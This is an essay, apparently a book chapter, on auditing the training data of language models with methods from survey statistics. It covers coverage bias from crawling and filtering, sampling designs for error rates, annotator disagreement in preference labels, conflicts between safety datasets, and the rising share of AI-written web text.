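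Websites that block crawlers leave gaps in web data, much as non-response does in surveys. Hugging Face warns users of the archive that its page counts depend on robots.txt files and limits on crawling speed, and do not measure popularity. Sites that block crawlers may well differ from those that don't. For example, a newspaper that sells subscriptions has more reason to block a crawler than a shop that wants to attract customers.

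Writing for Common Crawl, Skrenta (2026) said in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset should be representative of the open web in language, community and culture. It is hard to test how close the archive comes, because addresses ending in .com, .net and similar generic domains made up 55 percent of a 2025 crawl, and Common Crawl cannot assign them to a region. An auditor would have to work out the country of origin of those pages from their text.

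Language is easier to check, because software can identify it. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1 percent of the pages in the August 2026 crawl. The title's speaker count is a rough estimate, since the table has speaker figures for only seven of the languages. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and in December 2024 it started a project that asks speakers of other languages to help. A share just under 0.1 percent of the October archive would be about two million pages, so an auditor should report the amount of text in each language as well as its share.

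### What filters remove

Developers then discard most of the crawl. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several common filters to a sample of Common Crawl. A filter for English left 28.2 percent of the text, the rules behind the RefinedWeb corpus left 13 percent, and the full procedure for the DCLM-Baseline corpus left 2.1 percent.

Filtering this heavily can greatly change the mix of a corpus. Suppose a crawl contains 1,000,000 pages of parents asking about medicines and 100,000 pages of pharmacists answering. If a filter keeps 1 percent of the parents' pages and 5 percent of the pharmacists', 10,000 and 5,000 pages remain, and the ratio falls from ten to one to two to one. An auditor who has the text from before and after each filter can calculate the percentage kept for any group that software can identify.

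According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), filters that use Wikipedia and web pages shared on Reddit as examples of good text tend to favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used a classifier to look for African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak, in 12 public corpora. The classifier found it in only 0.007 percent of documents in RedPajama, or about 1 in 14,000, and in 0.0009 percent of those in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. The true shares may be even lower, because native speakers who read a sample of the texts it flagged often saw no features of the variety in them. Some were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

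The documents that did have such features were often poor examples of the dialect. Annotators thought 51 percent of those in C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. A sampling frame can include outsiders as well as omit members of the population, and this one did both. Adding more text that the classifier picks out could therefore make the representation worse.

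Of the 16 filters that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, though the pattern of wealth and education might suggest the opposite. An auditor evidently has to measure a filter's effect instead of guessing it from the examples of good text it uses. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than tweets and song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

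Filters can also remove text because of whom it mentions. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One was a list of sexual terms that the makers of C4 had used. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list caught 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. It also caught 99.3 percent of those mentioning Central Americans, while two classifiers caught 8.1 and 0.4 percent. Such a large gap suggests that the list flagged sentences for particular words rather than for their meaning.

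Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text that a filter had flagged. This is weak evidence about filtering in general, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students do not represent the public. But an auditor could easily repeat the check with more readers and a random sample of the discarded text.

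### Should training data be representative?

Developers don't usually try to make a corpus representative. OpenAI gave Wikipedia extra weight when it trained GPT-3, and DCLM's developers chose their quality classifier because it led to higher scores on general tests. If a skewed mix produces a better model, an auditor who calls it a coverage error seems to be applying the wrong standard.

This is a strong objection to treating every difference between the training data and the web as a fault. The web is not a natural target anyway, since much of it is advertising, duplicates and machine-generated text. Survey statisticians also deliberately oversample small groups to get enough cases, but they record each person's chance of selection so that they can correct for this when they calculate a national figure.

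However, "better" depends on the test. Deas and colleagues point out that African American Language is unlikely to appear in the usual benchmarks, which draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions. If a benchmark contains none, a filter that removes all of it from the training data would not lower the model's score. A developer who relies on that score has still chosen a population, the questions in the benchmark, and the auditor can ask whether they resemble the questions users will ask the model.

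The performance argument for heavy filtering may also weaken as computing power grows. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on small samples of Common Crawl, with and without filters. Small models did better with filtering, but large models trained for long enough did best without it, even when tested on predicting educational text. The researchers estimate that for their full pool of 240 trillion tokens, training without filters might give the best results from about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, an enormous amount of computing. Their result concerns general ability, so it does not show that unfiltered text would be good for a particular alignment purpose, and such text would be bad for keeping a model ignorant of hazardous biology.

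How representative the data should be depends on the model's purpose. If a model should reflect a public's values, its annotators should represent that public, and any mismatch is an error unless weighting can correct it. If a model should lack hazardous knowledge, the developer doesn't need a representative corpus, but the filter has to cover every hazardous topic in every language in the corpus. A model that should understand African American Language needs enough genuine examples of it, even if it always answers in standard English. In a study that Deas and colleagues cite, African American users preferred answers in standard English.

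For most purposes, an auditor can ask the developer for the mix of situations it intended and compare that with the data. Suppose the developer of a medical chatbot expects a quarter of questions about doses to come from parents, but only 150 of its 10,000 fine-tuning examples are about children. The developer might have deliberately concentrated on elderly patients, because they take more medicines at once and the risks are harder to judge. If nobody at the company can give a reason, the shortage is a coverage error, and the developer can start fixing it by collecting more examples about children.

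## Measuring errors in text and labels

Collecting more examples about children helps only if the doses in them are correct. A dataset can cover every situation a model will face and still contain false information, so the auditor also has to check for measurement error.

### Three meanings of accuracy

Errors are easiest to measure in labels that have a right answer. If an annotator marks whether the dose in a forum post agrees with the national formulary, an expert can check that label against the formulary.

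Preferences can't be checked against a reference book, but a recorded preference can still be wrong, for example because the annotator misread an answer or clicked the first one to save time. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from survey research, that a label should capture the judgement of the person who gives it. By that standard, a recorded preference is accurate if it matches what the annotator would choose after reading both answers and the instructions properly.

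Errors in web pages are harder to measure. A post claiming that antibiotics cure colds is false, but it also shows how people write about colds, and a model may need such posts to understand users who believe them. The auditor therefore needs separate figures for false claims, which count against the data only if the model is supposed to learn facts from that source, and for processing errors, which always count. For example, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) reports that 56 percent of the texts in a "cleaned" Somali web corpus contained garbled characters that a standard program could repair.

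### Drawing a sample

Once the auditor has defined an error, the procedure is much like a statistical office's check on its own coding:

1. List the sources, and split each one by language.
2. Draw items at random within each part.
3. Have two experts label each item without seeing the existing label, and a third settle their disagreements.
4. Calculate the error rate in each part with its 95 percent interval, then weight the parts by size to get the overall rate.

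Splitting error rates by source can reveal a bad source that an average would hide. If 90 percent of a dataset has a 2 percent error rate and the other 10 percent has a 30 percent error rate, the overall rate is 4.8 percent. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) treats each language as a separate unit for the same reason, since professionals may have translated most of the languages and a machine the rest. The split can also help a developer choose sources. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) compared four groups of web crawls and found that unnatural text was about half as common in the newer Common Crawl material as in the other three groups.

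The experts should also grade each error by its consequences. The audit design in *XHotpotQA* (2026), a set of questions in 24 languages, separates cosmetic errors from those that affect a score, change the reasoning or make the label invalid. In a post about medicines, a misspelt drug name might be cosmetic, while a missing decimal point could be dangerous.

The number of items depends on the error rate p and the margin d that the auditor will accept:

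n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

For an error rate of 5 percent and a margin of 1 percentage point, the sample size n is 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 documents. Halving the margin would require four times as many documents. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 1,825 documents are enough for a corpus of a million or a billion. But an auditor who wants the same precision for each of five sources needs about 9,125 documents in total.

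Audits of fine-tuning data are often much smaller. For *Multi-SFT* (2026), a multilingual collection of instructions and answers, two annotators graded each of 50 entries for most combinations of dataset and language. If 3 of 50 entries are wrong, the observed error rate is 6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 16 percent. The 12 wrong doses among 200 forum posts also give a rate of 6 percent, but the larger sample narrows the interval to between 3.5 and 10.2 percent.

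The formula assumes that the auditor draws each item independently from a complete list. Picking websites first and then reading several pages from each is often easier, but pages on one site tend to share authors, software and mistakes. If the auditor reads m pages per site, and r measures how alike pages on the same site are (0 if they are no more alike than any other pages, 1 if they are identical), the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 21 pages per site and an r of 0.1, the factor is 3, so the auditor needs 5,475 pages instead of 1,825. Reading fewer pages from more sites would reduce this factor.

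Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, examined 26.5 million Slovak documents from FineWeb2, a web corpus in more than a thousand languages. A single farm of machine-generated pages accounted for 5.32 percent of the documents but only 2,851 of the 351,844 hosts. An auditor who picked 100 hosts at random would have a 44 percent chance of missing the farm.

### What readers found in web text

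Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known audit of this kind, *Quality at a Glance*. They recruited 51 volunteers to check 205 corpora, each in one language or pair of languages, from five public datasets. For each corpus, one volunteer read up to 100 random lines and marked each one as the right language, the wrong language, or not language at all. In datasets of translated sentences, the volunteers also marked wrong translations.

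In 15 of the corpora, none of the sampled lines were usable, and in 87, fewer than half were. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in the mC4 dataset was actually Twi, a language of Ghana. One supposed translation paired an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence naming Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both sentences were true at the time, so either would be acceptable as ordinary text, but the pair would teach a translation model to change the facts.

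Developers could easily have overlooked these problems because the data for the largest languages was mostly fine. The table shows the share of correct lines, first with every language counted equally and then with each weighted by its size in the dataset.

| Dataset | Languages counted equally | Languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 24% | 51% |
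| OSCAR | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 72% | 93% |

A line drawn at random from mC4 has a 63 percent chance of being in one of eight big languages, and the text in each of them is of nearly perfect quality. The weighted figure is right for the dataset as a whole, but it is of little use to someone who wants a model to work in Hawaiian.

Kreutzer and colleagues call their figures rough estimates. They chose to include the smallest corpora, which makes the averages worse than a random choice of languages would, but they also told volunteers to be lenient. Even if a sample of 100 lines contains no correct ones, about 3 percent of the corpus could still be correct. Many volunteers did not speak the language they were checking and relied on dictionaries and web searches. On CCAligned, their judgments of whether text was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79 percent of the time. The researchers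 consider this strong evidence that non-speakers can do the work. That level of agreement is probably good enough to recognise a corpus that is half rubbish, but far too imprecise to measure an error rate of 5 percent.

Later audits had mixed results. *GlotCC* (2024) checked 653 languages in its own corpus and found that on average 93 percent of the text was in the right language. However, it left out languages that could not be identified, and text in the right language can still be useless. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) had fluent speakers read an average of 348 documents in each of 23 languages. Text in the wrong language was rare in most of them, but it made up 66 to 75 percent of the documents labelled Bosnian, which were mostly Serbian, and 19 to 31 percent of those labelled Asturian.

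Data quality is still poor for small languages. *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn* (Signoroni and Rychlý, 2026) used the 2021 method to audit corpora of Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. Only 12 percent of the sample from HPLT 3.0 was usable. NLLB has 8.7 million Lombard-English sentence pairs, but only 1 of the 100 sampled pairs was usable. All of the text sampled from CulturaX was in Lombard, but 93 percent of it was boilerplate, almost all of it short Wikipedia entries that bots had written about towns and stations. A single native speaker labelled the samples, so a second reader might change some borderline verdicts, but hardly the overall result. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) estimates that only 42.2 percent of the Yiddish documents in mC4 are genuine, good Yiddish.

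Reading random documents is a slow way to find faults in a corpus, so Šuppa and colleagues had an AI agent search the Slovak data for systematic faults and write a rule to select the documents affected by each one. Three runs cost less than $3 each and produced seven rules. A native speaker then labelled samples without knowing which rule, if any, had selected each document. For six of the rules, between 53 and 100 percent of the sampled documents were defective, compared with 2 of 25 documents drawn at random. For the seventh, which was meant to find a suspected farm of machine translations, only 1 of 14 was defective. The agent had evidently misjudged that group, which is a good reason to keep a human check. Simpler methods of choosing documents for the same AI model to read found at least as many confirmed problems per run, so the agent's main advantage was that it could count each problem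 across the whole corpus.

### Correcting for an imperfect classifier

Developers often run a classifier over a corpus and report the share of documents flagged. That share can differ from the true share of bad documents, because classifiers miss some bad documents and flag some good ones.

Suppose a classifier flags 2 percent of a corpus. Experts who check samples of bad and good documents find that it catches 80 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones. If the true share of bad documents is t, then:

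0.80 × t + 0.01 × (1 − t) = 0.02

t = (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) ≈ 0.013

The true share of bad documents is about 1.3 percent. In a million documents, the classifier would flag about 10,100 of the 12,700 bad ones and 9,900 good ones, so a developer who deleted everything it flagged would delete almost as many good documents as bad ones.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 1.5 percent of good documents, the true share is 0.6 percent, but if it wrongly flags 0.5 percent, the true share is 1.9 percent. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 good documents. These should come from the corpus under audit, because the rate may differ elsewhere. The same correction applies to human experts' judgments. If experts judge 5 percent of labels to be wrong, but they miss a tenth of the wrong labels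 and reject 1 percent of the right ones, the true error rate is about 4.5 percent.

Statistics Netherlands overestimated the number of online platforms when it used a model to look for them among the websites of Dutch businesses. Puts and colleagues report that half of the websites in the training set were platforms, although platforms make up only 0.22 percent of businesses with a website. The model classified 90 percent of websites correctly, but its estimate was 2,991 platforms for a set of websites that contained 69. Adjusting the model's probabilities for the rarity of platforms reduced the estimate to 637, and combining several adjusted models reduced it to 306, which was still more than four times the true number.

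Errors can also accumulate when one model is trained on another's labels. In a different project, a Dutch model for recognising innovative companies was 93 percent accurate. The researchers then used it to label a much larger and more representative set of websites and trained a new model on a sample of those labels. The new model was 88 percent accurate. Developers who use a model to label their preference data run the same risk.

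### How the task changes the labels

Some of annotators' mistakes are systematic. According to Eckman and colleagues, survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the available options. People often cut these steps short, for example by picking the first acceptable option, skipping the instructions, or pressing the same button for every item. Annotators have at least as much reason to do this as survey respondents, since they may judge hundreds of similar items in a row.

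The surrounding items can also affect how annotators judge a post, and a rude one can seem mild after an extremely hateful one. Suggested labels speed up the work, but annotators may trust them too much and overlook their errors. This problem matters more now that models can supply the suggestions. For the same reason, an auditor's experts should not see the existing labels.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how much the layout of a labelling task matters. They randomly assigned 917 American annotators to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets for offensive language and for hate speech. In each version, three people labelled each of the same 3,000 tweets. The researchers then trained a small language model on each set of labels and tested it on labels from all five versions. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of the models trained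 to detect offensive language.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech | Model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% |
| Separate screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% |
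| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% |

The one-screen layout produced the fewest marks of either kind. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice marked less offensive language when that question came second, perhaps because they were tired.

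Each version had about 9,000 labels, so the usual margin of error would be about 1 percentage point, but the layouts differed by as much as 7 points. An interval calculated from one layout therefore greatly understates the uncertainty. The effect on the trained models was smaller, at 3 points or less. The researchers chose many tweets that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so clear-cut items might be less sensitive to layout.

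Eckman and colleagues suggest several remedies from survey practice. Developers should write instructions that a 13-year-old could follow, put definitions in the question itself, test the task on a few people first, and show items in random order. They can also record how long annotators spend on each screen and include items with known answers to identify people who aren't reading. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested only some of this advice on labelling. The common worry that annotators will overuse a "don't know" option seems exaggerated. When an experiment offered one, fewer than 3 percent of annotators used it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

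An auditor who wants to check for these effects should ask for the order of the items, the time spent on each, and an identifier for each annotator. These records may not exist. Eckman (2024) notes in the course slides *Collecting High Quality Training Data* that most labelling tools do not collect them.

### Why human feedback is unreliable

People who label preference data often have to choose between two answers, even when neither is good. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, randomly sampled 160 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Three members of their laboratory judged the answers again, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and the majority vote decided each comparison.

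In 25 percent of the comparisons, reviewers preferred the answer that the original annotator had rejected, and in another 25 percent they considered both answers bad. In one example, a user asked for advice on robbing a neighbour's house, and both answers gave it. The original annotator had to choose one, and training would treat that choice as a sign of what people want.

These results do not show that a quarter of the dataset is mislabelled. With 160 comparisons, the interval for that figure runs from 19 to 32 percent. More importantly, the three reviewers were AI researchers from a single laboratory, and their preferences are no more correct than anyone else's. Their agreement score was also only 0.46, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

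Yeh and colleagues also looked at why people disagreed. They attributed only 2 percent of the low-agreement comparisons to plain mislabelling. In 37 percent, people applied the same standard with different strictness, and in 29 percent they applied different standards, such as whether a quick answer is better than a clarifying question. Another 28 percent were matters of taste. For example, a user who asks what to see in San Diego might like shopping or Legoland, and the annotator cannot know which. Most of these disagreements would remain even if every annotator were careful, so better training would solve only part of the problem. A "both are bad" option and more context about the user would probably help more.

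### When disagreement is information

Developers often combine several labels by keeping the one that most annotators chose. This treats disagreement as error, which works well for questions with a right answer. If three annotators each judge doses correctly 90 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. Keeping every label would also train the model on their mistakes.

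The opposing view is that disagreement can reflect real differences between people, which a developer shouldn't delete. Suppose 60 percent of the public prefer a cautious answer and 40 percent a bold one. The majority will favour the cautious answer 65 percent of the time with three annotators and about 98 percent of the time with 101. Adding annotators brings a factual label closer to the truth, but here it removes nearly all trace of a large minority's preference from the labels. Kern and colleagues avoided this by training their models on all three labels for each tweet.

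Their experiment also shows that the choice between the two views isn't always obvious. If every tweet either is or isn't hate speech, the differences in labels between layouts are errors. But if annotators answer a slightly different, equally legitimate question under each layout, all five sets of labels may be valid, and the developer changed the concept being measured by changing the layout. Kern and colleagues accept both readings and say that for some questions a true answer is hard or even impossible to determine. In those cases, the developer should at least document the layout.

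An auditor can get some evidence of whether annotators disagree because of noise or stable differences by asking the same people twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of which sentences annoy readers of research papers, annotators relabelled 40 earlier items from each batch without knowing that they were repeats. Suppose two different annotators agree only 70 percent of the time. If annotators repeat their own answers 95 percent of the time, most of the disagreement reflects stable differences between people. If they do so only 72 percent of the time, most of it is noise. The test is limited because people may remember their first answer, and someone who has misunderstood the instructions will misunderstand them both times.

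Readers sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. In the HPLT 3.0 audit, one Czech reader marked 34 percent of the texts as unnatural and another marked 1 percent. Oepen and colleagues attribute this to a vague definition as well as subjective judgement. Their published interval for Czech, 24 to 30 percent, accounts for sampling error but not for the choice of reader. The auditor should clarify what "unnatural" means and have the sample labelled again, since neither taking a majority vote nor keeping both labels would help here.

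Percentage agreement can also make annotators look more consistent than they are. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 forum posts as dangerous, but never the same post. Their agreement is 80%, but all of it comes from posts that neither flagged. If they had each flagged 10 posts at random, they would have agreed on 82 posts on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so a score that corrects for chance is slightly negative, at (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = −0.11.

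A single vote can combine a judgment of fact with a judgment of taste. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators prefer a friendly answer with the wrong drug dose to a curt one with the right dose. The 70 percent figure may accurately record what they like, but the developer still needs a pharmacist to check the doses before anyone votes on the tone.

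## Checking consistency between sources and over time

Two datasets can each pass a check for errors and still teach a model opposite behaviors. One company might instruct its annotators to refuse questions about overdoses while another instructs its annotators to answer them, and both groups might follow their instructions correctly. Statistical offices have a similar problem when two sound figures on the same subject disagree, and they assess it under a quality dimension called coherence.

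### How statistical offices reconcile their figures

*Coherence*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, defines coherent statistics as those that share concepts, classifications and methods, though their numbers don't have to match. *Principle 14*, from France's statistical office, INSEE, explains how the office applies the idea. Some figures do have to agree, so INSEE checks that it gets the same gross domestic product whether it calculates it from output, spending or income.

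Other figures will never match because they measure different things. INSEE's labour force survey counts people who are unemployed by the international definition, while the state employment agency counts the jobseekers registered with it. Suppose the survey counts 2.3 million unemployed people and the agency counts 3 million jobseekers. If 1 million registered jobseekers have some work or have stopped looking, and 300,000 unemployed people never registered, both figures are right (3 − 1 + 0.3 = 2.3). INSEE explains such differences when there is no point in removing them.

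A change of method can create a false trend, which statisticians call a break in the series. INSEE compares results from before and after the change, recalculates the older figures where it can, and otherwise warns readers.

A developer can do the same when a labelling guide changes. Suppose annotators marked 12 percent of requests as harmful under the old guide and 18 percent of newer requests under the new one. The auditor has annotators relabel a random sample of the old requests under the new guide to find out whether requests have become more harmful. If they mark 17 percent as harmful, the change of guide accounts for five of the six percentage points of the increase.

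### Two guides and one request

Suppose a developer combines two fine-tuning sets for a medical chatbot, and both contain the question "How many of these painkillers are too many?" The annotation guide for the first set requires annotators to refuse questions about overdoses and offer a crisis line, because the user may be thinking of suicide. The guide for the second requires them to give the maximum daily dose, because most people who ask want to avoid an accident. Both teams follow their guides perfectly, so checking each set against its own guide would reveal no errors.

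To find the conflict, the auditor draws 100 requests from each set and has new annotators label all 200 under both guides, without seeing the existing labels. The auditor randomly assigns each annotator to one guide, so that differences between annotators are not mistaken for differences between guides. The results might be as follows.

| | Guide B: answer | Guide B: refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Guide A: answer | 150 | 2 |
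| Guide A: refuse | 38 | 10 |

The guides agree on 160 of the 200 requests, or 80 percent. Of the 40 disagreements, 38 go in the same direction, whereas careless mistakes would probably have gone in both. The auditor reads those 38 and finds that 33 are about overdoses. The developer can settle these with one rule, such as answering unless the user shows signs of distress, and relabel the affected examples in both sets.

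If the developer trains on both sets unchanged, the model may learn to tell them apart by style and refuse whenever a question is worded like those in the first set. Adding each set's guide to the prompt could help, but *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) warns that a guide that never changes becomes a signal of which dataset an example comes from.

The auditor can run a similar check within one set by using software to list pairs of nearly identical requests that have opposite labels. Some of these pairs will be labeled correctly, because a single word such as "child" can change the right answer.

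### What safety datasets mean by "harmful"

Public datasets conflict in a similar way. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* distinguishes at least three meanings of "AI safety" in the literature: avoiding harmful content, resisting attempts to trick the model into producing what it should refuse, and acting safely when it can use tools. A dataset that covers one of these may contain nothing on the others.

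Datasets also differ in whether they label the user's request alone or the request together with the answer. In an audit of 1,050 request-answer pairs, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) found that the request's label matched a judgement of the whole exchange only 57 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Both labels can be right even when they differ, because an exchange is harmless if the model refuses a harmful request. A developer who merges the two kinds of label under the name "harmful" would be combining different statistics.

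In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to bring nine safety datasets under one classification with 15 categories of harm. They had three models from different companies relabel all 32,460 items, and accepted a label only if the models agreed on both the verdict and the categories. The models disagreed on 12,327 items, or 38 percent, which the researchers sent to human judges. No human judge reviewed the other 62 percent in this process, so any mistake that all three models shared would have remained.

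Relabelling often changes the verdict on hard cases. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to work out what the user wanted before judging a request. The new labels matched the original ones for 72 percent of the requests. The researchers had picked requests that were difficult for a classifier, so the mismatch in the whole dataset is probably much smaller. A changed label also does not prove that the old one was wrong. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled samples from several safety benchmarks under one policy and attributes many of the changes to different policies or borderline cases.

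### How much annotators decide for themselves

Labels can also contradict a developer's written principles, and the principles can contradict one another. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls the freedom this leaves to annotators "discretion". The paper studies two preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, using 21 principles that an earlier project had collected from the public. GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair followed each principle better, or whether neither did.

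This sorts the pairs into three groups. In the first, the principles agree, meaning at least one favours an answer and none favours the other. In the second, the principles conflict, and in the third, none favours either answer. Annotators have to choose between principles only when they conflict, which happened in 15 to 20 percent of pairs.

Even where the principles agreed, the human label contradicted them in 28.9 percent of HH-RLHF pairs and 14.4 percent of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators were never given these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its annotators use their own intuitions about what was harmful. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response the principles favored in some pairs. When it acted as an annotator, it contradicted the agreed verdict less than 1 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence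 that the verdicts were right, because GPT-4o had produced them itself.

The researchers calculated how often annotators sided with each principle when it conflicted with each of the others, and ranked the principles accordingly. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked high, while being helpful and protecting free speech ranked low, though annotators didn't side with any principle every time.

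The researchers trained two reward models, which score answers, on HH-RLHF. These reward models put 14 and 21 percent of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. Two chatbots trained with them reversed 71 and 44 percent of the pairs, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers did not train, reversed about 35 percent. These models are old now, but an auditor can still use the method, preferably with the developer's actual principles and with people checking a sample of the judgements.

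### Old pages and repeated pages

Principles, guides and the facts that web pages describe can change from one year to the next, so an auditor also has to check timeliness, starting with when each page was written. The crawl date gives only the latest date this could have been, and Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of 10 to 15 percent of pages in its web samples. A ten-year-old explanation of how a medicine works may still be accurate even if the dosing advice beside it is out of date. Norms change too, and a term that doctors once used for a disability may now be an insult.

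Combining web snapshots makes this worse. Common Crawl published 71 between January 2019 and August 2026. Suppose a health site corrected a wrong dose in January 2022, and every crawl captured the page. The 30 earlier snapshots would contain the wrong dose and the 41 later ones the right dose. Software that removes exact duplicates would keep one copy of each version, so the model would be trained on both doses equally often. To avoid this, the developer can group copies by web address and keep the latest, unless the purpose requires older text.

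Some repetition in training data is deliberate. According to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), the makers of FineWeb-2-HQ, a dataset used to train the model Apertus, removed duplicates and then put back up to eight copies of good documents that were common on the web. This is a form of weighting, so an auditor should ask for a list of the documents and the number of copies of each.

### How much of the web is AI-written

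Newer snapshots also contain more AI-written text. Two estimates from 2026 differ widely, although both used the same archive and the same main detector. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on 10 percent of English-language pages in July. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share in August at about 24 percent of pages in all languages and 32.8 percent of English-only pages.

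A statistician would try to reconcile the two figures for English. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which left about 58 percent of captured pages. If nearly all the flagged pages in the Pew sample were long enough to be included, the flagged share of pages that long would be about 17 percent (10 ÷ 0.58). Visokay and colleagues also corrected for the detector's errors. If the detector identifies 72 percent of AI text, as it did in tests on fully AI-written English, and wrongly flags just under 2 percent of human text, the share rises to about 22 percent.

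This rough calculation accounts for about half of the gap. The teams' different detector thresholds may explain some of the rest. At Pew's threshold, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent of English-only pages in the other study. Pew's sample may also have included bilingual pages, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 20.2 percent of those contain AI text.

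The published interval for the 24 percent estimate, 22.9 to 24.4, is probably too narrow. On real web pages, the second detector was hardly better than chance. In the only test collection available for other languages, the main detector caught just 36 percent of the AI text, which came from 2023 models. The model also does not account for the similarity between pages on the same site. The upward trend is much more certain, since both studies found it. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

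New pages contain much more AI text than the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI text on 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Rates also differ by source. Visokay and colleagues estimate 29.5 percent for .com addresses and about 6 percent for .gov and .edu.

None of these figures gives the share of AI text in a training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that filtering by rules and language reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion. Rules against very short or repetitive pages may well favour fluent AI text, and keeping only English probably raises its share too. An auditor therefore has to measure the share after filtering.

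### What training on AI-written text does

Researchers worry mainly about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare content disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 admits ignorance about a medicine, and a model that reproduces this rate writes 1,000 texts for its successor. The chance that none of them contains an admission is 37 percent (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a successor trained only on those texts would have no example to learn from.

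Developers can usually keep the human text and add to it. *Context Collapse* (2026), a research survey, reports a proof that doing so limits how far models drift from the original data, and experiments on several kinds of model support this. But it reports another theoretical result that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

These findings seem to conflict, partly because researchers define collapse differently. A model whose drift has a limit can still be worse than one trained on human text alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a model has collapsed if it does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. Researchers also haven't settled how much human text is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small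 fixed proportions are insufficient and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

Auditors have to weigh timeliness against human authorship. Text from before 2022 contains almost no AI writing but may give outdated medical doses, while recent text is more up to date but more often AI-written. A developer could use old text for language and general knowledge, and recent pages from known medical sources for doses. In each new version of the corpus, the auditor can then count the rare examples that the alignment purpose depends on, such as admissions of ignorance.

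### When consistency goes too far

An auditor can do damage by treating every difference as a fault. If annotators in two countries disagree about how frankly a chatbot should discuss death with a patient, imposing a single guide would make the labels uniform by overruling one of the countries. Coherence in official statistics does not require this. INSEE publishes both a French consumer price index and one that follows European rules, because they serve different purposes. A developer can likewise keep both sets of labels, name the guide used for each, and decide openly which set to use where.

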